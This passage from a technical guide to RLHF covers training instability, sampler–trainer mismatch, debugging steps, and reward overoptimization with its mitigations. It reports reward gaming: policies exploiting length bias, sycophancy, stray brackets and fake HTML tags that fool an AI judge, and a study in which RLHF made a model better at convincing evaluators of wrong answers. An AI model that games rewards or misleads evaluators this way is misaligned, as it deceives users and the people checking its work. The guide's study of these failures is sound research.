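| KL penalty, sequence-level loss and bounded rewards | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 68.6 | 65.7 | 86.2 | 73.8 |
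| No KL penalty, token-level loss, unbounded rewards | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 68.5 | 65.9 | 86.3 | 75.0 |

With the larger reward model, training was stable without any of the three measures, and most scores were slightly higher without them. Wang and colleagues concluded that developers should use these techniques only when a run shows signs of instability. The higher scores in the second table are not evidence about the reward models, because the policies differ. The evidence on reward model size comes from the earlier comparison, which used one policy throughout. Every run in the first table had a KL penalty, so the table cannot be used to measure the penalty's effect.

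Unfamiliar prompts could make runs collapse, so the researchers took RLHF prompts only from the reward model's preference data. They also removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts, because including mathematics had lowered AIME 2025 scores by 2%. Larger reward models handled unfamiliar answers better, which may be why the 72-billion-parameter model needed less intervention.

Two other choices probably helped. The researchers made a single update from each batch, so the policy never trained on answers from an older version of itself. They also sampled RLHF answers at a temperature of 0.6, which favors likely tokens. In a later training stage on programming problems, temperatures up to 1.0 improved accuracy but could make entropy explode.

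### How loss averaging affects length

The change from token-level to sequence-level loss is small in code but changes which answers count most. A token-level loss averages over every token in the batch, while a sequence-level loss averages within each answer first:

$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i |y_i|}, \qquad L_{\text{sequence}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$$

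Here $\ell_{i,t}$ is the loss on token $t$ of answer $i$, $|y_i|$ is that answer's length and $G$ is the number of answers.

Suppose a batch contains one answer of 100 tokens and another of 900, both with the same positive advantage. The longer answer supplies 90% of the update with the token-level loss, but half with the sequence-level loss. If the reward model already gives longer answers higher scores, the token-level loss strengthens that bias.

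The sequence-level loss has its own drawback because it corrects long, rambling failures only weakly. A bad answer of 900 tokens gets a ninth as much correction per token as a bad answer of 100 tokens. This is one reason developers usually prefer the token-level loss for long reasoning. Switching to the token-level loss makes sense when answer length is rising along with the reward.

### One outlier in a group of four

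A reward model trained on comparisons has no upper or lower limit on its scores, so an unfamiliar answer can get an extreme score. To limit the effect of such scores, Wang and colleagues subtracted the group's mean from each score, divided the result by the group's standard deviation, and applied tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

Suppose four answers to a prompt score 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 9.0. The mean is 3.025 and the standard deviation is 3.45. The last column of the table shows a different repair, which caps the raw scores before normalizing them. If recent scores averaged 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the cap is three standard deviations above that average, the 9.0 becomes 1.6.

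| Score | Normalized without the 9.0 | Normalized with it | After tanh | Capped, then normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.27 | −0.59 | −0.53 | −0.65 |
| 1.2 | 1.34 | −0.53 | −0.48 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −1.07 | −0.62 | −0.55 | −1.03 |
| 9.0 | – | 1.73 | 0.94 | 1.59 |

Without the outlier, the answers that scored 1.2 and 0.9 end up 2.41 apart. The outlier shrinks this difference to 0.09, so the policy learns mainly to write more answers like the fourth and learns almost nothing about which of the ordinary answers is better.

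The tanh step roughly halves the push toward the outlier but doesn't restore the lost differences. If GRPO normalizes the bounded scores again, as its standard formula does, the results are −0.59, −0.52, −0.62 and 1.73, almost the same as before. A team that adds the tanh step should check whether its code normalizes afterward.

Capping the raw score first keeps a difference of 1.12 between the second and third answers. PPO-max used this kind of cap, based on a running record of past rewards. The cap works well only if that record is sensible, and it lowers the score of an excellent answer just as it lowers a mistakenly high score. Someone should therefore read the answers that hit the cap, which are also the best place to look for reward gaming.

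Developers sometimes create outliers deliberately. Nemotron-Cascade's penalty for mixed languages flattens the differences among the other answers in a group in the same way.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Some runs collapse even though the rewards are correct. Large projects generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. The trainer then updates a policy slightly different from the one that generated the answers.

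*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates this cause by comparing vLLM, a widely used sampler, with a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. In tests on mathematics problems with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the vLLM run improved until step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. The matched run, which differed only in its sampler, reached 0.753.

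Their GRPO runs with a smaller model show how easy it is to miss the problem on a dashboard. PPO and GRPO compare each token's current probability with its probability at sampling time, which the trainer can either recompute or take from the sampler's record. When the trainer recomputed it, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps while the KL estimates between successive policies stayed almost flat, and the gradient spiked only later. When the trainer used the sampler's record, the reward also fell to about 0.4, without a corresponding spike in the loss. The matched run stayed near 0.93, and runs with two other random seeds led to the same conclusion.

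A few tokens can cause most of the instability even when the average disagreement between the sampler and the trainer is tiny. In the reinforcement learning runs for *LongCat-Next* (2026), a multimodal model, the sampler might give a token a probability above 40% and the trainer only 1%, while the other tokens in the answer differed by about 0.1 percentage points. One such token was sometimes enough to trigger collapse, and entropy and gradient size surged together.

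Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A small rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model chooses, and the error then grows through the later layers. They also derive how a disagreement changes the ratio of the trainer's probability $p$ to the sampler's:

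$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the ratio is 2.37 for a token with $p = 0.2$ but only 1.02 for one with $p = 0.99$. A fixed limit on the ratio therefore acts mostly on tokens the policy was unsure about, even when the underlying disagreement is the same.

Multiplying each token's update by the ratio $k$ corrects the mismatch on average. But a few very large ratios add so much noise that the correction made Yu and colleagues' bound on the update's error more than 20 times as large. Developers therefore cap the ratio. Yu and colleagues use a tighter cap for more probable tokens, which gave the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for each of three mixture-of-experts models.

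The studies disagree about whether such corrections are enough. For LongCat-Next, the corrections delayed the explosion in entropy by only a few steps, and the developers had to strictly filter out the affected data. In the experiments with the matched sampler, capping individual tokens and rejecting whole answers with too much accumulated disagreement came close to the matched run. Both results favor discarding the worst answers over giving them less weight.

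Removing the disagreement between the trainer and the sampler is safer. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to BF16, a 16-bit number format with a wide range but coarse rounding. FP16 uses the same memory and rounds eight times more finely near 1. Switching to FP16 may not be enough for mixture-of-experts models, for which some developers also make the trainer reuse the sampler's choice of subnetworks. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes making the two programs match exactly and cites a run by the company Fireworks with the model GLM-5.2. Clipping discarded about 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20 when the programs were mismatched. With exact matching, clipping discarded no tokens and training stayed stable.

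Most of this evidence comes from long mathematical answers with checkable rewards. Shorter RLHF answers give errors less room to build up, but the mismatch doesn't depend on where the reward comes from.

### Random seeds and plain bugs

Two runs with identical settings can end differently because they sample different answers. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off their main human evaluation because they had no estimate of the largest source of variation, the randomness between training runs. People preferred their Reddit summarizer trained on 60,000 labels to the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, a result the team attributed to noise. Abahana similarly found more reward hacking with a KL coefficient of 0.03 (9.4%) than with 0.01 (0.8%), although a stronger penalty should reduce it. Each coefficient was run only once.

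A developer who changes a setting after a collapse and sees the next run succeed may only have had better luck. If the model is small enough, running three seeds with the old setting and three with the new one is a reasonable minimum test. For a large model, restarting twice from a checkpoint saved shortly before the collapse takes less compute. If both restarts fail at about the same step, the cause is probably in the data or the settings. If only one fails, the run is only marginally stable.

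Some bugs can be detected at the first training step, before the model has changed, when the ratio between a token's current and original probability should be exactly 1. verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls*, a guide to training software for image generators, describes a bug that makes this ratio average 0.99996, with all the clipping on one side. The program calculated probabilities from precise numbers but stored rounded versions of them. This test has to use the original probability recorded by the sampler, because a trainer that recomputes it will get a ratio of 1 even if the sampler and trainer disagree.

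Training on a trivial reward can also expose faults. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes testing a new trainer by rewarding a 600-million-parameter model for writing short answers, which any working algorithm should learn within a few steps. The run failed to converge because small differences in precision triggered PPO's clipping when the policy hadn't really changed. The test used no preference data or reward model, so neither could have caused the failure.

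The 2019 sign error at OpenAI, which trained a fluent model to produce the worst-rated text, is harder to detect from metrics. KL divergence and entropy could have looked normal, and if the software logged the reversed reward, that curve would have risen as expected. Reading a few samples would have revealed the problem at once. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeler halt a training run, modeled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

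### An order of repairs

Changing five settings at once may rescue a run, but nobody will know why. The steps below start with the cheapest and most informative.

1. Pause the run, keep the last good checkpoint, and read about 20 answers from before and after the trouble started. Include the highest-scoring ones. This takes less than an hour and separates gaming, repetition and reversed goals from purely numerical trouble.
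2. Check the software. Score a few pairs in which one answer is plainly better, to confirm the sign of the reward. Compare the sampler's recorded probabilities with the trainer's before any update, looking at the largest differences as well as the average. Then train briefly with a reward for short answers.
3. Break the results down by prompt. If the trouble comes from subjects the reward model never saw in training, remove those prompts. If a few extreme scores dominate their groups, cap the raw scores.
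4. Restart from the last good checkpoint with the same settings and a new seed, at least twice. This shows whether the failure is repeatable, and later repairs need it as a baseline.
5. Make the updates gentler. Use one pass over each batch and lower the learning rate. If KL divergence is running away, add a KL penalty or raise its coefficient.
6. If answers are getting longer as the reward rises, switch to a sequence-level loss. Compare checkpoints with a measure that adjusts for length, because the longest stable run may not contain the best one.
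7. Replace the reward model with a larger one, or collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain it. This costs the most, but if the policy is exploiting errors in the scores, the earlier steps mostly slow it down.

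## Reward gaming and how to limit it

A stable training run can still make a model worse. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever scores well, including answers that score well by mistake. This happens even when the reward model has no particular bias, because selecting answers for their high scores also favors those whose scores are much too high.

### Why the best score contains a large error

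In best-of-16 sampling, a model writes 16 answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The largest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer scores about 2.5 above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so true quality accounts for only half of this gain, or about 1.25, and the rest is error.

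*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, for normal distributions, the real share of the gain is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error's were 0.5 instead of 1, the share would be 80%.

Under these assumptions, selecting from more answers always helps. The highest-scoring of 256 answers has a score of about 4.0 and a true quality of about 2.0. A few very large errors can make the selected answers worse, but normal, independent errors can only inflate their scores.

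Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an odd phrase that makes the reward model give it 100 points, although its true quality is average. The other answers are unchanged.

| Answers sampled | Chance that one has the phrase | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 4.1 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 10% | 12.7 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 64.9 | 0.84 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 99.4 | 0.02 |

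True quality rises at first, then falls almost back to where it started, while the score keeps climbing. Training past the peak is overoptimization.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The KL penalty is supposed to stop the policy before it reaches such answers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it may not if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

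The proof uses a policy that behaves like the reference model nearly all the time but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous error. If a fraction $10/t$ of its answers have an error of at least $t$, its average reward rises by about 10 points, whatever $t$ is. The table compares the KL divergence this requires under a heavy tail, where errors above $t$ have probability $1/t^3$, and under a light tail, where they have probability $e^{-t}$.

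| Size of the error | How often the policy uses it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |

With a heavy tail, the policy can get the same 10 points at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The penalty then barely affects the policy, and its answers are on average no better than the reference model's. With a light tail, the extreme answers are so rare that making them even slightly common requires a large KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

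They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia-1.4B. Scores for random text and for answers from a Llama model mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on Starling was ambiguous. They also searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the reference model, but the policy's average reward would rise by only about 0.02 points.

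Catastrophic failure of this kind is therefore possible in principle, but nobody has shown it in ordinary RLHF. The policies in the proof exist, but Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase reward and KL divergence together than to find them. The positive result is no guarantee either, because it requires independence, and real errors depend on the answer. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes its largest errors on rambling ones. Capping reward scores rules out the heavy-tailed case, which is another argument for doing so.

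### Where true quality peaks

Measuring overoptimization with human raters would take a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard of quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used 90% of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

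They wrote their findings in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score follows one curve for best-of-$n$ sampling and another for reinforcement learning with PPO:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak.

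| Method | Peak at $d$ equal to | Gain at the peak | KL divergence at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | 4 times that at the peak |
| Reinforcement learning | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ | 7.4 times that at the peak |

In reinforcement learning, the location of the peak is very sensitive to the constants. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at $d = 4.5$, or 20 nats. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 moves it to $d = 2.7$, or 7.4 nats. A KL divergence that was safe in one run may therefore not be safe with a different reward model.

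Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and the curve then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so developers could optimize against them further. Proxies of every size were little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A KL penalty worked like early stopping. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

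They attribute most of the $\beta$ term to answers unlike the proxy reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps doing so long after extra length has stopped helping. One of their examples of this uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as the prompt.

| Candidates | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
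|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy had only 12 million parameters, and it passed over the right answer once it had 30 candidates. But the gold model also scored the pothole answer above the sponge answer. The gold model stands in for human judgment and makes errors of its own, and the experiment can't measure how far its scores differ from what people want. Overoptimization also occurred without random label noise, since the gold model always chose the answer it scored higher.

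An earlier experiment with human judges found a curve of the same general shape. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies against an early version of their reward model, using a range of KL coefficients, and labelers compared the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

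### DPO, larger models and more data

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it has the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC, testing seven values of the KL coefficient for each, and used GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference model. Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. When the coefficient was small, policies often performed best after training on a quarter of the data.

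The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion one did so much less, especially with IPO. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, whose 1.2- and 6-billion-parameter policies peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, but they enlarged only the policy. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger implicit reward model. A policy that outgrows its reward model can do worse, as NVIDIA found with Nemotron 3 Ultra.

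The newest of these studies asks how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model each answer's quality as an independent normal draw with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to say where it should go. Doubling the data adds at most 0.7 nats to the useful KL divergence. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter if $p$ is close to 1.

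Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain grew as the square root of $\log M$, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99. The trend held, with a slightly looser fit, when they sampled labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them.

That is encouraging about random noise, but the reversed labels were mostly on close pairs and did not favor any particular kind of answer. The experiments also selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training a policy. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

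### Length and agreement

Length is the most familiar feature for a policy to exploit. Stiennon and colleagues tested their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model on summaries that someone had improved by shortening them. The model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people chose it 76.4% of the time. Their policy also wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered its win rate by about 5 points, to 65%, so length explained part of the improvement but far from all of it.

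According to a summary in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a model that Singhal and colleagues trained in 2023 on a reward learned from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange produced long answers of lower quality. Nemotron-Cascade's policy behaved similarly when trained with its smallest reward model.

Penalizing length doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, the policy still overoptimized, and they thought the correction might have made this worse. They also found that the implicit reward followed answer length most closely for the smallest model and for policies that had to stay near the reference model. A model with little room to change apparently learns the simplest patterns in the data first, such as length. A strong KL penalty may therefore fail to limit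 a length bias.

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is harder to see because the answer looks reasonable to the person reading it. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. Sycophancy also led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. A developer can test a reward model for it by adding opposite user opinions to two copies of a factual question and scoring the same accurate answer to both. If the score drops sharply when the answer contradicts the user, reinforcement learning will probably teach the policy to agree with users.

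### Evaluators who became worse at spotting wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF could make a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a competition-style problem.

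The researchers trained the question-answering model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with PPO against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly relied on a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

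The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question, the students had ten minutes per program, and both groups earned more for correct judgments. None of the evaluators knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers counted false positives, which are wrong answers that an evaluator accepted, only on items that both versions of the model got wrong.

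| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings, and in the first, the evaluators did worse than a coin flip. The evaluators kept up their effort. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the full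 test suite, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% but failed the evaluator's first test.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut the passages to roughly 480 tokens during training, which made 86–88% of the questions unanswerable by GPT-4o's estimate. The reward models were never given the passage. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't score answers for correctness, so training could only reward persuasive arguments.

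A rerun of the experiment fixed two faults by using the general reward model and giving both models the full passage. It also switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward gaming disappeared. When the two faults were reintroduced with the newer model and the reasoning still in place, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward gaming didn't return. So the original result also depended on the older model or the way it answered.

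Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. In the programming setting, the code cut short about a third of the problems and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have favored the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained model still stands. But the experiment is much weaker evidence about a well-built RLHF run than the paper's title suggests, because it shows what happens when neither the reward model nor the policy can check the facts. That situation isn't rare. Labelers face it when they compare two summaries of a long contract without opening the contract. Developers should give labelers and reward models the material they need to check an answer, and enough time to use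 it.

### Several reward models and uncertainty penalties

In the best-of-16 example, if the errors of four reward models were independent, averaging their scores would cut the error variance to a quarter. The chosen answer's true quality would rise from 1.25 to 1.58, close to the 1.77 that a perfect judge would achieve. But reward models trained on the same comparisons share whatever habits the labelers had. If half the error variance is common to all four, the true quality would rise only to 1.39, and even an unlimited number of such models couldn't raise it above 1.44.

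A developer can also subtract a multiple of the spread between the models' scores from their average. Suppose four reward models give one answer scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and another answer 1.0, 1.2, 2.4 and 5.0. The second answer has the higher average, 2.4 against 2.0. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the second answer's score to 0.8 and the first's to 1.9. This works well against strange answers that only one model overrates, but it doesn't help with a padded answer that all four overrate.

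*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) reports that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Abahana tested an uncertainty penalty and found a reduction in reward hacking too small to distinguish from chance.

Training and running several large reward models takes a lot of compute, so *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the uncertainty into a single model. An ordinary reward model turns an answer into a long list of features and adds them up with positive and negative weights. The Bayesian model replaces the features with non-negative factors, most of them near zero for any given answer, and treats both the factors and their weights as random variables. The reward is still a weighted sum, $r = \theta^\top\Phi$, where $\theta$ holds the answer's factors and $\Phi$ the weights.

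A spread in $\theta$ represents ambiguity about the answer, and a spread in $\Phi$ represents uncertainty about what people value. The preference for few active factors is meant to remove accidental patterns such as length. Duan and colleagues report less overoptimization than with strong alternatives and better results on unfamiliar data. However, the method keeps the factors that best predict the labels, so it may well keep length if the labelers really did favor long answers.

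### Replacing the KL penalty

A different measure of distance can close the loophole that heavy-tailed errors open. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan have proposed the chi-squared divergence, which for a language model is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y|x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - 1$$

Squaring the probability heavily penalizes a policy for making a rare answer more likely. Across the three heavy-tailed policies in the earlier table, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.02 nats, while the chi-squared divergence rises from about 10,000 to about 1,000,000. Any policy can raise its average error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the error's standard deviation under the reference model. If that standard deviation is finite, a policy with a small chi-squared divergence can't gain much from errors.

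The chi-squared penalty is just as large when the rare answer is a good one. Raising an excellent answer from 10% to 50% gives a chi-squared divergence of 1.8, while raising it from 0.1% to 50% gives 249. The corresponding KL divergences are 0.5 and 2.8 nats. A chi-squared penalty therefore suits a policy that already gives good answers fairly often, but it could stop a weaker policy from learning much.

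Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, don't measure distance from the reference model at all. They argue that gamed rewards tend to be sharp peaks, where a small change in the answer makes a large difference to the score. Their method maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$$

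where $\nabla J$ is the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the policy's weights and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the extra term, the trainer moves the weights slightly along the gradient, computes the gradient again and takes the difference. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

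They compared it with a KL penalty and with reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. GPT-4.1-nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. The table gives win rates against reference answers for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
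| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The researchers tuned the strength of each method separately, which makes the comparison fair, but only the 1.5B figures come from several runs of the whole process. In those runs, gradient regularization helped most with the weaker reward models, and resets did slightly better with the strongest one. The largest effect came in a mathematics task where a small language model judged the answers. Without a penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It ended at 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. In similar runs, a smaller policy added stray brackets and made-up HTML tags that fooled the judge.

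The theory behind the method assumes that the true reward is smooth and that answers vary continuously, but text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also point out that the method could steer the policy toward a reward that is flat and wrong. They saw no such case, but a length bias may be one, because a few extra words change the score only a little. They also tested only small policies. The method looks most useful against tricks that depend on exact wording or formatting, and a developer who uses it still needs a separate check for padding.

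### Fresh comparisons on the current policy

None of these methods tells the reward model anything new about what people want. New comparisons do, and Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate how much they might help. If the developer divides a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the predicted gold score becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

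With the made-up constants $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a policy at $d = 4.5$ gains 1.8 from a single reward model and 4.3 from four rounds.

That is surely too optimistic. The formula assumes that each new reward model is as accurate around the current policy as the first was around the original, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it. It also can't hold for very large $k$. But human evaluations of the 2019 summarizers and of Bai and colleagues' weekly updates did favor models trained with fresh labels, as the formula predicts. Fresh labels can't correct a taste the labelers share, though, such as the 2019 labelers' liking for copied sentences.

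Persuasive errors are a more serious version of the same problem. If labelers accept 65% of wrong answers, new comparisons will teach the reward model that many of those answers are good. Collecting more comparisons helps only if the labelers get better evidence or more time.

### When repeated retraining reinforces an error

Retraining can go wrong even when the labels are accurate. In each round, the new comparisons are of the policy's own answers, so the policy determines what the reward model learns from. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows how this can turn into a loop. The policy moves toward answers that the reward model overrates, these answers dominate the next dataset, and the retrained model has the same error or a larger one.

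Suppose the reward model overrates long answers and the policy learns to write only long ones. Labelers then compare long answers only with each other. They can judge accurately which is better, but their comparisons can't show that a short answer would have beaten both, so the reward model's mistake goes uncorrected.

Gauthier and colleagues derive what a far-sighted policy would do. The effect of the policy's weights on its eventual reward has two parts: the ordinary policy gradient, and a term for how today's answers will change tomorrow's reward model. PPO and its relatives ignore the second part. In a simplified setting where the reward model learns numerical ratings, the missing term for an answer is approximately

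$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\rVert^2$$

where $U$ is the true quality and the last factor measures how strongly training on this answer would change its own score. An overrated answer loses reward because the next reward model would mark it down anyway. If an answer has a score of 3, a true quality of 1 and a last factor of 0.5, the correction is −1, which brings the score down to 2. An accurately scored answer at 2.5 would now be the better choice.

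An answer's true quality is unknown in practice, so the method estimates the correction from two successive reward models. If retraining lowered an answer's score from 3.4 to 3.0, the old model had probably overrated it, and the method subtracts a further amount proportional to the drop.

They tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B over 500 rounds. In each round the policy generated eight answers and trained on the one with the highest corrected score. Another copy of the same small model supplied the preferences, and Qwen3.5-9B compared the final policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The version that used the true preferences beat standard repeated RLHF in 63% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. The practical version won 55%, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties.

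The first result overstates the benefit of foresight, because that version also used the correct preferences to choose among the answers, which would help any method. The second is a small improvement in one small experiment. The theory assumes that the reward model has a single best fit to its data, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true of large neural networks. In their simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true quality, and a larger reward model often avoided collapse without any correction.

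A simpler precaution is to retrain on all the comparisons collected so far, not just the latest batch, as Stiennon and colleagues did. This keeps older kinds of answer in the data. A team can also include some pairs in every round that compare a current answer with one from the original model or an earlier policy, so that labelers can reject a habit that appears in all of the current policy's answers. If the newest reward model is less accurate than earlier ones on carefully judged pairs from the first round, the loop may already have started.

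## Keeping the writing fluent and varied

Training can change how a model writes even while its answers stay correct and its scores rise. At worst, the model stops producing natural language. More often, it stays fluent but develops habits, such as overusing a particular word or image. It can also lose variety, giving nearly identical answers to the same prompt even though each one reads well. These changes have different causes, and a KL penalty that prevents gibberish may do little about habits or lack of variety.

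### Text that stops being language

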